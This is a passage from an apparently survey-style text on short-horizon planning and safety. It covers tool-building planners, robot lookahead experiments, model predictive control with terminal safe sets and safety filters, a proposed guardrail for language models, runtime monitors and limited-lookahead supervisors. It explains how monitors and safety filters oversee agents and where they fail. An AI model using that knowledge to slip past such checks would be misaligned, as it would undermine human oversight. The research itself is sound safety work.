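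In the formal example, a planner must determine whether a hidden digit is 0 or 1. It can run a weak test at a cost of 1, or it can build a series of tools, each of which requires the one before, and then use an exact test. If there are three tools to build and the planner looks only two steps ahead, it sees a cost but no benefit in starting the first one. The weak test always provides a little information, so the planner chooses that. It faces the same decision after every test and never builds anything. If the weak test is right 51% of the time, the planner needs about 3,300 tests on average to become 95% sure. If each tool costs 3, building all three and using the exact test would have cost 10 in total and given a certain answer.

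To test this, Hassoon and Dredze hid a function inside simulated logic circuits. They varied the planner's horizon, H, and the number of tools it needed. The planner succeeded only when the number of tools was smaller than H, because the measurement takes one more step. For example, a chain of three tools required a horizon of four. Each of the 20 combinations gave the same result in all five circuits. Every fixed horizon therefore fails on some chain that a longer horizon would solve.

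Their own planner, CG-Plan, solved chains of every length they tried. It adds an estimate of the cost of the missing tools, which makes up for a short horizon just as a good score for the corridor did in the two-door example. In the main experiment, which required two tools, CG-Plan found the right answer in all 100 circuits at an average cost of 9.2. A planner that maximised immediate information built no tools and failed in all 100, even with a budget of 30. When the researchers strengthened the weak signals, this planner also succeeded, at a lower cost than CG-Plan.

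A full search needs much more computation as the horizon grows. With 11 possible actions, it examined 135 positions per decision at a horizon of two, 1,571 at three and 18,661 at four. A search that sampled random sequences did better, solving the two-tool case with 300 simulations per decision and a five-tool case with 3,000. The researchers had given it the same information as CG-Plan about which tools led to which tests.

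Hassoon and Dredze designed these cases to expose the problem and do not claim that long chains are common in real science. They also point out that their theorem may not cover a language model's scores, because those scores may favour building tools for reasons unrelated to information inside the model's horizon. For instance, a model trained on many accounts of laboratory work may have learned that instruments tend to prove useful later.

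### One-step lookahead as a safety check

Lookahead can also make an agent worse. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to stop simulated household robots from creating hazards, such as leaving a stove on after cooking. One baseline was a one-step lookahead. At each step, the model controlling the robot proposed two actions. The program tried each in the simulator, restored the original state, and had the same model rate the safety of each result from 0 to 1. The robot then took the higher-rated action.

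On 32 tasks from the IS-Bench benchmark, the robot completed 21 without lookahead, one of them safely, and seven with lookahead, none safely. In two altered versions of the benchmark, lookahead cut the number of completed tasks by more than two-thirds and hardly changed the number completed safely.

The program's scoring method probably explains much of this. It rated only safety, so an action that achieved nothing could score higher than one that advanced the task. Many hazards also depend on what the robot does later. Just after the robot turns on a stove, the state of the kitchen doesn't show whether it will turn the stove off. IS-Bench checks 244 of its 321 safety conditions only at the end of a task, usually far beyond a one-step horizon. The experiment is therefore evidence against this combination of a short horizon, two candidates and a safety-only score, but only weak evidence about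 lookahead in general.

Lee and colleagues had more success with training. They rewound unsafe runs to the step that caused the hazard and used feedback from a second model to get a safe alternative from the first. They then trained the first model to prefer the safe action in that situation without the feedback. The trained robot completed 19 of the 32 tasks, nine of them safely, while choosing its actions one at a time without search. Like the ALFWorld result, this suggests that an agent can act one step at a time and still take later consequences into account. The figures are uncertain because the sample is small and the researchers used the same 32 tasks to choose which version of the model to report. The trained robot still left a hazard behind at the end of nine tasks.

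### Competence up to a given depth

An agent that succeeds on simple goals may fail on more complex ones, so a claim about its competence should state how complex a goal it covers. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) measures this by a goal's depth, the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. "Reach the store room" has a depth of 1, even if the store room is a thousand steps away. "Collect the key, open the store room and return the key" has a depth of 3.

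In their definition, an agent is competent up to depth n with a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The standard allows for goals that are hard for everyone and requires nothing beyond depth n.

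Richens and colleagues prove that an agent competent at depths greater than 1 must have learned something about how its environment works. From its choices alone, they can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

One can recover an agent's model of its environment by offering it a choice between two incompatible goals, observing which one it pursues, and repeating this with other pairs. If the agent achieves half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) on goals of depth 101, the error in estimating a transition probability of P = 0.5 is at most 0.1. An agent that maintains this success rate on very deep goals must therefore have learned an accurate model of its environment. The theorem does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan, but it does imply that an agent can choose one action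 at a time, with no visible search, and still have the knowledge that planning would require.

At depth 1 the formula divides by zero, so it puts no limit on the error. A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals due immediately after their first action. Their choices do not constrain any of the transition probabilities, so such an agent can act optimally for these goals without a model of the world. Neither theorem covers goals of depth 1 with no deadline, such as reaching the store room eventually.

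An agent that is competent only at depth 1 may reliably collect a key, open a door or return a key when asked to do only one of these, but its users have no grounds to expect it to do all three in order. To get the whole sequence, they have to set the sub-goals one at a time and check each result, which makes them responsible for the order. An inspector also cannot count on recovering a model of the world from the agent's choices, and would need to test the full sequence directly.

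Both theorems assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake. Without that assumption, even well-ordered sub-goals may not be enough, because an agent competent only at depth 1 may reach its current sub-goal by a route that rules out the next one, much as the agent in the maze did when it used its first key on the wrong door.

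## Controllers that replan over a short window

Model predictive control (MPC) applies a receding horizon to machinery and industrial processes. A car cannot undo hitting a wall the way an agent can sometimes go back after following a wrong link in a database. Control engineers have therefore worked out conditions under which a controller that looks only a short way ahead never enters a state it cannot recover from.

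An MPC controller has a model that predicts how the machine will respond to commands. It also has a list of constraints, such as the strength of a motor or the position of a wall. It repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the model to predict where different sequences of commands would lead over a fixed planning horizon, which engineers also call a window.
3. Rule out every sequence that breaks a constraint within the window, and pick the cheapest of the rest. (Engineers usually minimise a cost, such as fuel or distance from a target, instead of maximising a reward.)
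4. Carry out the first command and return to step 1.

A fast machine may repeat this cycle many times a second. One robot arm described below plans 0.6 seconds ahead and replans 20 times a second.

*Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) describes MPC as replacing an infinite-horizon problem, which is generally intractable, with a series of finite ones. The shorter window can make the controller unstable, meaning that it may not bring the machine to its target and keep it there, and can also make it unsafe.

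### A safe plan that ends in a crash

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, its top speed, towards a wall 45 m away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The controller plans two seconds ahead in steps of half a second. Its only constraint is to avoid the wall, and its objective rewards speed.

If the car holds its speed for two seconds, it covers 40 m and ends 5 m short of the wall. This plan breaks no constraint, so the controller carries out the first half-second of it. The car is now 35 m from the wall, and the controller plans again. Full braking for two seconds would cover

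20 × 2 − ½ × 5 × 2² = 30 m,

so the controller still finds a valid plan. It doesn't even need to brake fully, since braking at 3 m/s² would cover only 34 m. But a car with speed v and braking b needs v²/2b to stop, which in this case is 400/10 = 40 m. The car is in a trap. Even if it brakes fully from this point on, it will hit the wall at about 7 m/s.

The controller would detect this late. If it braked fully, it would still find a valid plan half a second later and would run out of valid plans only after a full second. As with the chess program's doomed bishop, the loss lies just past where the search stops. At 45 m the car had 5 m to spare, and the controller used up that margin without detecting that it was doing so.

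### Ending every plan in a terminal safe set

The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal safe set. In this example, the set contains every state in which the car has room to stop, meaning its distance to the wall is at least v²/10. The fallback behaviour is full braking, which reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so a car that starts braking in the set stays in it until it stops.

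At 45 m, the controller now rejects the plan to hold 20 m/s, because it would end 5 m from the wall with a stopping distance of 40 m. One valid plan is to brake at half strength for 0.5 seconds and at full strength for the other 1.5 seconds, ending 12.8 m from the wall with a stopping distance of 12.7 m. The controller still plans only two seconds ahead and doesn't compute the rest of the stop. The terminal safe set serves as an end-of-horizon estimate with two values, acceptable and unacceptable.

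This rule gives the controller a property called recursive feasibility: if it has a valid plan now, it will have one at every later step. To prove this, suppose the current plan consists of N commands, u₀ to uₙ₋₁ (with n = N), which take the machine through the states x₁ to xₙ. No state breaks a constraint, and xₙ is in the terminal safe set. The controller carries out u₀ and reaches x₁. It can then make a new plan as follows:

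- It drops u₀ and keeps the other commands. These lead through x₂ to xₙ, as before, and break no constraint.
- It appends the fallback command for xₙ. Because xₙ is in the terminal safe set, this command is allowed and leads to another state in the set.

The new plan has N commands, breaks no constraint and ends in the terminal safe set, so it is valid. The same argument applies at every later step. The controller may well find a better plan, but the proof requires only that one valid plan exists.

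A similar argument can show that the machine reaches its target. The engineer adds a terminal cost to each plan, which estimates the cost remaining after the plan ends. She chooses it so that each fallback step lowers it by at least the cost of that step. Dropping the first command and appending the fallback then lowers the planned total by at least the cost of the step just taken. The total cannot fall below zero, so the cost of each step must shrink towards zero, which happens only as the machine approaches its target. Without this condition, the guarantee covers only safety, so a car that stays parked forever would satisfy it.

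The safety proof depends on three assumptions.

**The model is correct, or its error has a known bound.** The proof assumes that u₀ leads to x₁. If worn brakes slow the car by only 4.5 m/s², it needs 44 m to stop from 20 m/s, and a plan that leaves 40 m ends in a crash. An engineer who knows that the deceleration is between 4 and 5 m/s² can restore the guarantee by planning with 4, but the plan must then leave 50 m, which is usually more than the car needs.

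The terminal safe set must be invariant, meaning that once the machine is in the set, the fallback keeps it there forever. For example, room to stop is not enough if the car is on a slope and would roll forward after stopping.

**The controller starts with a valid plan.** No valid plan exists at 35 m and 20 m/s. A controller with a terminal safe set would detect this immediately, a second earlier than a controller without one, but could not prevent the crash.

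### A safety filter around any planner

The terminal safe set can also protect a machine even if its planner doesn't account for the set. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) puts the safe-set test in a separate program called a predictive safety filter. The planner might be a neural network that is still learning, or a student driver.

At each step, the planner proposes a command. The filter searches for a backup plan that breaks no constraint, ends in the terminal safe set, and begins with a command as close as possible to the proposed one. It carries out that first command. If the proposal is safe, the filter passes it on unchanged. If the planner proposes holding 20 m/s at 45 m from the wall, the filter brakes at about 2.4 m/s², which is the gentlest first command that still leaves room to stop.

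Wabersich and Zeilinger require only that the fallback keep the machine within its constraints forever, not that it keep the machine in the terminal safe set. The proof above therefore does not quite apply, and the filter sometimes finds no backup plan of full length. It then looks for a plan one step shorter, which always exists because the rest of its previous plan is one. If necessary, it keeps shortening the plan until the machine reaches the terminal safe set, where the fallback takes over.

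Safety therefore does not depend on the planner's foresight, although performance still does. A greedy agent with a safety filter would take the left door in the two-door example, because losing a reward of 10 breaks no constraint. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that keeping a system safe is generally easier than controlling it well, which is a reason to separate the two. Shields for game-playing agents, covered in the next section, also separate safety from the choice of moves.

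The filter also works with a model learned from data. It tightens the constraints along each backup plan to leave room for prediction errors, and it plans only through states where the model is reliable enough. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for any amount of tightening, there is a level of model error below which the system stays safe with a chosen probability. This holds for all future time, provided the filter has a valid plan at the start and the machine can correct small deviations from a plan. The theorem does not specify how large the model error can be, and Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest finding the limit by simulation.

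In a simulated test of the filter, a learning program had to swing a pendulum from hanging down (0°) to pointing up (180°) without passing 185° or going below −60°. The terminal safe set contained slow-moving states within 30° of hanging down, and the fallback was to apply no force. The filter planned 20 steps ahead. With the chosen settings, the safety margin grew from zero at the start of a plan to about 38% of each limit at the end. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, without breaking a constraint, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning program broke the constraints. The method can therefore work on a small problem with two state variables, but a single simulation is weak evidence of how often it would fail.

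Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) later acknowledged in *Predictive control barrier functions* that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They added a second planning problem, which always has a solution because the controller may break constraints for a penalty. Its solutions steer the system back towards states where the original filter works, but they cannot guarantee that nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

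### A longer window instead of a safe set

A long enough window can make a terminal safe set unnecessary. In the braking example, where the car takes at most four seconds to stop from its top speed, a 4.5-second window is enough. Suppose the controller has a plan that avoids the wall for 4.5 seconds, and it carries out the first half-second. If the car then brakes fully, it will never be further along the road than the plan would have taken it, so it cannot hit the wall in the remaining four seconds, and by the end of them it will have stopped.

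The control theorist Grüne and his coauthors have studied the general conditions under which replanning over a short window works. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results. If the controller knew the exact long-run costs, each step would reduce the remaining cost by the cost of that step. Grüne (2012) requires only that the planned cost fall by some fixed fraction of the step's cost. With a long enough window and a suitable limit on the cost of steering the system to its target, this condition holds and the system settles at the target.

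Grüne's result also requires the permitted states to form an invariant set, meaning that from any permitted state the controller can stay within the set. Perez and colleagues call this very hard to ensure. The car does not meet the condition, because it is permitted to be 35 m from the wall at 20 m/s, where it can no longer avoid a crash. If the condition holds only near the target, a long enough window can still guarantee valid plans from some starting states. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann (2014) remove even this local requirement, but their method typically needs very long windows.

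Perez and colleagues' own method works with a shorter window. The controller plans N steps and then a further tail, whose costs it multiplies by a weight λ. The tail takes the place of a hand-designed terminal cost. The method relies on a region around the target where a controller with a horizon as long as the tail already works. The region contains every state from which the cheapest tail costs at most β, and every step outside it costs at least d. Perez and colleagues prove that if the best plan does not enter the region by step N, it must cost more than

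Nd + λβ.

If the best plan's cost is no higher than this threshold, the plan must reach the region, and the controller is safe and stable from that starting state. An engineer can check this condition without designing a terminal safe set or a fallback.

A larger λ certifies more starting states but weakens the performance guarantee, which is only that the total cost will be at most λ times the lowest possible. In their example, a system with two state variables and a combined horizon of 16 steps, they raised λ from about 1.3 to 10,000. At 10,000 the guarantee is almost meaningless, although the actual cost may be far below the bound.

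### Learning the safe set for a robot arm

A terminal safe set that is too small forces the controller to reject good plans. In *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) try to use the largest possible set. Their method uses a margin that measures how far a state is from breaking a constraint. The safety value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does all it can to keep the margin large. The controller can stay safe forever from any state whose value is zero or more. A negative value means that the state already breaks a constraint or will lead to a violation whatever the controller does.

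For the car, the margin is the distance to the wall, and the safety value is that distance minus v²/10. At 20 m/s, the value is +5 at 45 m from the wall and −5 at 35 m. A function that gives this value for every state is called a reachability value function, because it describes which failures the system can still avoid. Wang and colleagues require each plan to end in a state with a value of at least zero. They prove that this ensures recursive feasibility for any window length if the function is exact and the machine starts in a safe state.

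Programs can compute the function accurately on a grid for systems with up to about five variables. The robot arm in this study has 14, a position and a speed for each of seven joints, so a trained neural network approximates the function instead. In simulation, the arm had weakened motors and had to carry a heavy load around an obstacle. The tests compared three controllers from 100 random starting positions: plain MPC, plain MPC with a filter that used the learned function to correct its commands, and MPC with the function as a terminal constraint. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

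| Planning horizon | Plain MPC | MPC with filter | Terminal constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps (0.24 s) | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 steps (0.32 s) | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| 10 steps (0.40 s) | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 12 steps (0.48 s) | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 15 steps (0.60 s) | 84% | 82% | 88% |

The learned function helped a lot at the shortest horizon, where plain MPC often took a short path to its goal and ended up where it could not avoid the obstacle. At horizons of 10 steps or more, plain MPC did nearly as well. With 100 runs per figure, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, so the results do not show whether the filter or the terminal constraint is safer.

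The arm collided in 83 of its 500 runs with the terminal constraint, although in theory the constraint should have prevented every collision. In 72 of those 83 runs, the arm was still in the learned safe set when the controller first failed to find a plan that met the constraint. The researchers attribute this to the learned function, which can change so sharply between nearby states that the optimiser has trouble with it. The proof shows that a valid plan exists, but the controller can still fail to find it. The controller might avoid some of these failures if it kept the rest of its last valid plan in reserve, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter does.

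In the collision-free runs with a 10-step horizon, the terminal constraint also kept the arm farther from its goal, at an average of 43 cm compared with 38 cm for plain MPC. It increased average planning time from 16 to 30 milliseconds, out of the 40 available per step.

The researchers then ran ten trials on a real arm, with a virtual obstacle and stricter speed limits. The arm avoided the obstacle in eight of the ten with the terminal constraint, four with the filter and three with plain MPC. The load weighed 7.5 kg rather than the 6.8 kg used in the model, so the controller tolerated at least a small error. Ten trials are too few to measure a failure rate, but they suggest that the terminal constraint's advantage also holds outside simulation.

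### Applying lookahead to language models

In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) propose similar safeguards for foundation models (large models, such as language models, trained on broad data). They treat a conversation as a system whose state includes everything said so far, and the model's next reply as an action that changes that state. A safeguard should allow only replies that keep the conversation within a set of safe states.

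In their design, an observer program checks each reply against a list of rules before the user sees it. It can approve the reply, ask the model for another or substitute a fallback. The researchers have used versions of this design for small talk, in-home autism therapy and calming pupils in schools. These versions can use the conversation's history but do not simulate how it might continue.

The paper proposes lookahead as an extension but does not test it. The observer would use a language model to generate several plausible continuations of the conversation. In the paper's example, a user tells a mental-health program that nobody would care if he disappeared, and the program drafts a sympathetic reply suggesting that he rest and think about it again tomorrow. A check of that reply alone might find nothing wrong. But if the user often says in the simulated conversations that he has already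 decided to act, the observer would reject the draft and start a crisis protocol instead.

The proposal could catch some mistakes that a one-step check misses, but it lacks most of what the car's guarantee depends on. Nobody has a bound on how far a simulated user may differ from the real one. A short simulation that ends calmly also does not show that the conversation can stay safe afterwards, just as two seconds without a collision did not show that the car could stop. A comparable guarantee would require the simulation to end in a state from which the fallback, such as handing over to a trained person, is known to work. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no absolute formal guarantee because it relies on approximate measures of social behaviour.

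In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Sifakis describes a planner for changing environments that builds a tree of possible futures, as a chess program does, treating the environment as the opponent. The planner must find choices that keep the agent safe whatever the environment does and still allow it to reach its goal. Sifakis argues that reasoning in language models produces fixed sequences of actions, which cannot respond to unexpected events, and that standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward without ensuring that every action is safe.

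The first of these criticisms applies less to agents that alternate reasoning with action, as ReAct does, because they can replan when something changes. But the car replanned twice a second and still drove into a trap. Sifakis's stronger point is that replanning guarantees safety only if each plan leaves the agent able to cope with whatever happens next.

### When nobody knows the safe set

The main objection to terminal safe sets is that someone must already know which states are safe. For the car, finding them takes one line of algebra. For an agent that writes software or talks to people, a designer would have to define harm, predict how the world responds to the agent, and find a fallback that always works. Even stopping may be harmful if the agent is halfway through moving a company's records. A designer who could do all three would already have solved much of the safety problem.

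A small, conservative safe set is enough for the proof, so the designer need not know the whole safe set. Lookahead extends the small set to every state from which the controller can reach it within its horizon. In the pendulum experiment, Wabersich and Zeilinger specified only a set of low-speed states near the bottom, and the filter computed which other states were safe.

However, a small safe set limits performance. Suppose the car's designer knows only that a stationary car is safe, and requires every two-second plan to end with the car at rest. Braking at 5 m/s², the car can stop in two seconds only from 10 m/s or less, so the controller can never let it go faster, even on an empty road a kilometre long. A four-second window would raise the limit to 20 m/s. A designer who knows less about the safe set therefore needs a longer window to get the same performance.

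Another option is to learn the set, as Wang and colleagues did. A learned set can be larger, but they state that their learned function has no formal guarantee. As a precaution, they required the safety value to exceed zero by a small buffer of 0.05. They warn that a larger buffer can make valid plans harder for the optimiser to find, so extra caution does not always make the controller safer.

A controller can also avoid states that its model does not cover well and expand its range as it collects data. This works for a pendulum that starts in a familiar position. In an open-ended setting, the familiar region may be so small that no valid plan exists at the start. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that the designer must then change the safety margins or improve the model. Neither a conservative safe set nor a learned one protects against a hazard missing from the model, such as a second car that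 the controller cannot detect. Where nobody can specify a safe set, designers can write objectives that discourage irreversible actions. A later section covers these objectives.

Where a terminal safe set is available, it also makes a controller easier to judge. An evaluator of the car only has to check whether a plan ends with enough room to stop, whereas finding a chess program's mistake may require searching further than the program did. The plan to hold 20 m/s at 45 m fails this test, and the evaluator can tell before the car moves. If a plan passes the test and the car still crashes because its brakes were worn, the controller chose correctly given its model. The evaluator then has to ask whether the person who entered 5 m/s² as the braking deceleration should have allowed for wear.

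## Monitors, supervisors and shields that see only part of a run

An evaluator watching an agent at work also has limited foresight, because the run could continue in many ways. The run so far may be enough to decide whether some requirements are met, but others remain undecided however long the evaluator watches. Researchers in runtime verification, the checking of programs while they run, have worked out which requirements are in each group.

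### Safety and liveness

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a requirement as the set of runs that meet it. They represent a program that stops by repeating its last state forever.

A safety property, such as "never enter the store room", is a requirement whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. Once the agent has gone in, nothing it does later can undo the violation. A liveness property, such as "eventually return the key", is a requirement that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. An agent that has kept the key for a million steps could still return it on the next one.

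Many requirements are neither purely safety properties nor purely liveness properties. "Return the key, and stay out of the store room until then" combines a safety property (no entry before the return) with a liveness property (the return happens eventually). Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement can be split into a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part contains every run that never reaches a point where meeting the requirement has become impossible. The liveness part contains every run that either meets the requirement or breaks the safety part. Any run in both parts therefore meets the requirement.

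The second part is a liveness property because every finite stretch of behaviour can be continued in a way that satisfies it. If the agent can still meet the requirement, any continuation that does so also satisfies the second part. If the agent can't, it has already broken the safety part, and every continuation satisfies the second part.

### Three verdicts

A monitor is a program that reads a run step by step and gives a verdict after each step. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts:

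- **Satisfied**, if every possible continuation meets the requirement.
- **Violated**, if no possible continuation meets it.
- **Inconclusive**, in all other cases.

They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts, success and failure, would be misleading. In their example, a program must not start parallel tasks before it has finished setting itself up. Starting one too early permanently violates the requirement, and finishing setup first permanently satisfies it. Until one of these happens, the monitor would have to report a success or a failure that has not occurred.

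The monitor tracks whether the run could still continue in a way that meets the requirement and whether it could still continue in a way that breaks it. It gives a final verdict as soon as one of these becomes impossible, and no monitor could do so earlier without knowing more about the system. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the requirement. But for the practical requirements that Bauer and colleagues tried, the number of states was in the same range as the requirement's length.

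| Requirement | Type | Monitor reports "violated" | Monitor reports "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never enter the store room | Safety | On entry | Never |
| Eventually return the key | Liveness | Never | On return |
| Return the key within ten steps | Safety | After ten steps without a return | On return, if in time |
| Every request is eventually answered | Liveness | Never | Never |

These verdicts apply to an unfinished run. If somebody switches the agent off for good while it still has the key, the run is complete and the agent has failed to return the key.

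### Why some requirements never get a verdict

A monitor cannot tell from any finite run whether an agent satisfies the requirement "every request is eventually answered". If the agent has answered all hundred requests so far, it could still leave the next one unanswered forever, so the monitor cannot report that the requirement is satisfied. If one request has been waiting for a thousand steps, the agent could still answer it and every later request, so the monitor cannot report a violation either. The monitor for this requirement therefore has a single state, "inconclusive".

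This problem is common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 requirements from a collection of patterns that software engineers often use. In 43 cases (44 by another count in the same paper), the monitor could never give a final verdict.

If a monitor for a safety property returns "inconclusive" forever, the agent has complied, because the monitor would have detected any violation. This is not true of every requirement that a monitor can sometimes settle. Suppose an agent must wait in the hall or the corridor until a bell rings, or stay in the hall forever. If the bell never rings, an agent that always stays in the hall complies, but one that always stays in the corridor does not. The monitor returns "inconclusive" forever in both cases.

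Researchers have tried to make the inconclusive cases more informative. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a refinement with the verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false". The requirement "never enter the store room" is presumably true if the agent has not yet entered, and "eventually return the key" is presumably false while the agent still has the key. These verdicts describe the run so far, and the next step may reverse them. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020) proposes a more robust interpretation of requirements, which lets monitors settle more of them.

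Statistics can also help when a three-valued monitor is inconclusive. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 50% chance of answering a waiting request. The request could wait forever, so the monitor never reaches a conclusive verdict, even though the probability of an endless wait is zero. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the three verdicts with a prediction and a confidence score. The method guarantees that the prediction will eventually be correct and that the confidence will then grow without bound. This guarantee is less useful to an evaluator who has to decide today, because it has no time limit.

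A monitor can also use a model of the system. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor that accounts for both how the system can behave and what the observer can see. Suppose the agent must return a key but drops the only one down a drain from which nobody can recover it. A monitor without a model still treats returning the key as possible, so its verdict stays inconclusive. If the model includes the drain and the observer saw the key fall, the monitor with the model can detect the trap and report a violation at once. An inaccurate model can lead it to report the wrong verdict.

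### What a deadline gains and loses

"Answer every request within ten steps" is a safety property, so the monitor can report a violation once a request has waited more than ten steps. An agent that always meets the deadline also meets the original requirement. The monitor still cannot report final success, because the agent could miss a later deadline.

The main drawback is that the deadline rules out some acceptable behaviour. Under a ten-step deadline, an agent that answers on the eleventh step fails, even if the answer was worth waiting for. Whoever writes the rule must know in advance how long a good answer takes, so the writer now needs some of the foresight that the evaluator would have needed. The writer cannot avoid this by requiring only that some unspecified deadline exist. That requirement is another liveness property, because a longer deadline could accommodate any finite delay.

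A deadline also gives no guidance after the agent has missed it. An agent that still has the key after ten steps has failed, and returning it on step 20 does not change the verdict. If the owner still wants the key back, the rule needs a second part, such as a penalty for each further step of delay.

Even with a deadline, an ordinary monitor may detect a failure too late to prevent it. Suppose the agent has used five of its ten steps and is six steps away from the key's owner. It has broken no rule yet, but it can no longer arrive in time. A monitor needs a map to report the violation now rather than after the tenth step. To prevent the violation, a program would have to block the step that took the agent too far away.

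### Supervisors with an N-step view

A discrete event system changes through separate events, such as a machine finishing a part or an aircraft entering an airspace. A supervisor is a program that keeps such a system within its rules by blocking certain events, such as the start of a job. It cannot block others, such as a breakdown.

If engineers have a complete model, they can compute in advance the largest set of behaviours that stays within the rules whatever the unblockable events do. A supervisor with full foresight permits exactly this set. For many systems the computation is impractical, because there are too many states or because the system changes while it runs. Chung, Lafortune and Lin (1992), in *Limited lookahead policies in supervisory control of discrete event systems*, proposed a supervisor that looks only N events ahead. After each event, it does the following:

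1. It builds a tree of all sequences of up to N events that could come next.
2. It removes every sequence that breaks a rule.
3. It labels the remaining sequences that reach the edge of the tree either all as allowed or all as forbidden.
4. It works back through the tree and removes every sequence from which an unblockable event could lead to a forbidden one.
5. It permits the next events that remain and blocks the others where it can.

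This is a receding horizon, and the label in step 3 is the end-of-horizon estimate. Researchers call a supervisor optimistic if it allows everything at the end of the horizon and conservative if it forbids everything there.

Suppose a machine makes parts in batches of three and drops them one at a time onto a tray. The tray holds four parts, and the only rule is that it must not overflow. The supervisor can block the start of a batch but cannot stop the parts from dropping once the batch has started. While the machine is idle, a worker can remove parts one at a time, and the supervisor can block each removal too.

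If there are two parts on the tray, a new batch will make it overflow. The overflow comes at the fourth event in the sequence start, part, part, part. An optimistic supervisor with N = 3 looks only as far as the second part, which exactly fills the tray, so it permits the start. After the start, its new tree includes the overflow, but the supervisor can no longer prevent it.

A conservative supervisor has the opposite problem. Suppose the tray is empty, so a batch is safe. With N = 4, the sequence "start, part, part, part" ends at the edge of the tree, where the supervisor forbids everything. It cannot block the parts, so it blocks the start. If the tray is empty when work begins, the machine will never run. With N = 5, the same sequence ends one event before the edge. The machine is then idle and the tray is within its limit, so the supervisor permits the start.

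| Supervisor | 0 or 1 parts on the tray | 2 parts | 3 or 4 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full foresight | Permits start | Blocks start | Blocks start |
| Optimistic, N = 3 | Permits start | Permits start (overflow) | Blocks start |
| Optimistic, N = 4 | Permits start | Blocks start | Blocks start |
| Conservative, N = 4 | Blocks start | Blocks start | Blocks start |
| Conservative, N = 5 | Permits start | Blocks start | Blocks start |

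*Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Moulton, Marasco and Rudie, 2020) explains the guarantees that Chung and colleagues proved. The optimistic supervisor never blocks anything that a supervisor with full foresight would permit, but it can let the system into a trap. The conservative supervisor may block harmless events, but it never lets the system into a trap if it can find a safe course at the start. It permits an event only if it could then bring the system, before the edge of the tree, to a point where no unblockable event can follow. This resembles requiring every plan for the car to end with the car at rest, which is a small terminal safe set.

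A longer window never makes the optimistic supervisor more permissive or the conservative one more restrictive. In some games, however, searching deeper made a chess-like program's decisions worse. The results differ because the program's scores can be too high or too low, while each supervisor's labels can be wrong in only one direction. Looking further ahead can only replace some of those labels with facts.

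### How far the supervisor must look

Even so, lengthening the window does not always let the supervisor do as well as one with full foresight. If there is no limit to how many unblockable events can occur in a row, a violation may lie beyond any window, however long.

When the rules only forbid things, as in the tray example, the condition depends on u, the largest number of unblockable events that can occur in a row. An optimistic supervisor matches full foresight if N is at least u + 1, which covers one event it can block and all the unblockable events that might follow. A conservative supervisor needs N to be at least u + 2, because it must also look one event past the last unblockable event to check that no more can come. It must also have a safe course at the start. With batches of three parts, u = 3, so the optimistic supervisor needs a window of four events and the conservative one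 needs five, as the table shows.

A short window is enough under this condition, but someone has to know u, which is a property of the whole system, like the car's longest stopping time.

Kumar, Cheung and Marcus use such facts directly in *Extension based Limited Lookahead Supervision of Discrete Event Systems*. Their supervisor assumes that any sequence of events not ruled out by known facts could follow the edge of the tree, and checks these continuations against the rules instead of labelling the edge as allowed or forbidden. They prove that this supervisor is in general less restrictive than the conservative one and has many of the same desirable properties. In the tray example, a supervisor given the fact that at most three parts can come in a row needs only N = 3. It looks as far as the second part and allows for one more, so it permits the start when the tray is empty and blocks it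 when the tray already holds two parts.

A supervisor may need a much longer window when the rules require the system to finish its tasks. Moulton and colleagues illustrate this with an airfield where aircraft circle clockwise through sections of airspace. No two aircraft may occupy the same section, and the supervisor may not delay an arriving aircraft by more than one of its own actions. The supervisor also cannot block neighbouring controllers' notices that an aircraft is about to arrive. In the first version of the problem, even full foresight could not guarantee safety, because the neighbours could send aircraft faster than the airfield could make room for them.

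The researchers then limited the traffic to five aircraft at a time and required gaps between arrivals and between departures. At most two unblockable events could occur in a row, but an optimistic supervisor needed a window of 29 events. No window was long enough for a conservative supervisor, because another aircraft might always arrive before all the tasks were complete. When the researchers counted every safe state as an acceptable end, a window of 33 was enough.

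Chung and colleagues later shortened the search of the tree by stopping along a branch as soon as its status was clear. They also added a third label, "undecided", which ranks between allowed and forbidden, much as "inconclusive" does for a monitor. According to Moulton and colleagues, their simulations examined significantly less of the tree. But a supervisor still has to permit or block the next event, so it cannot leave its decision open as a monitor can.

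### Five steps of foresight in Atari games

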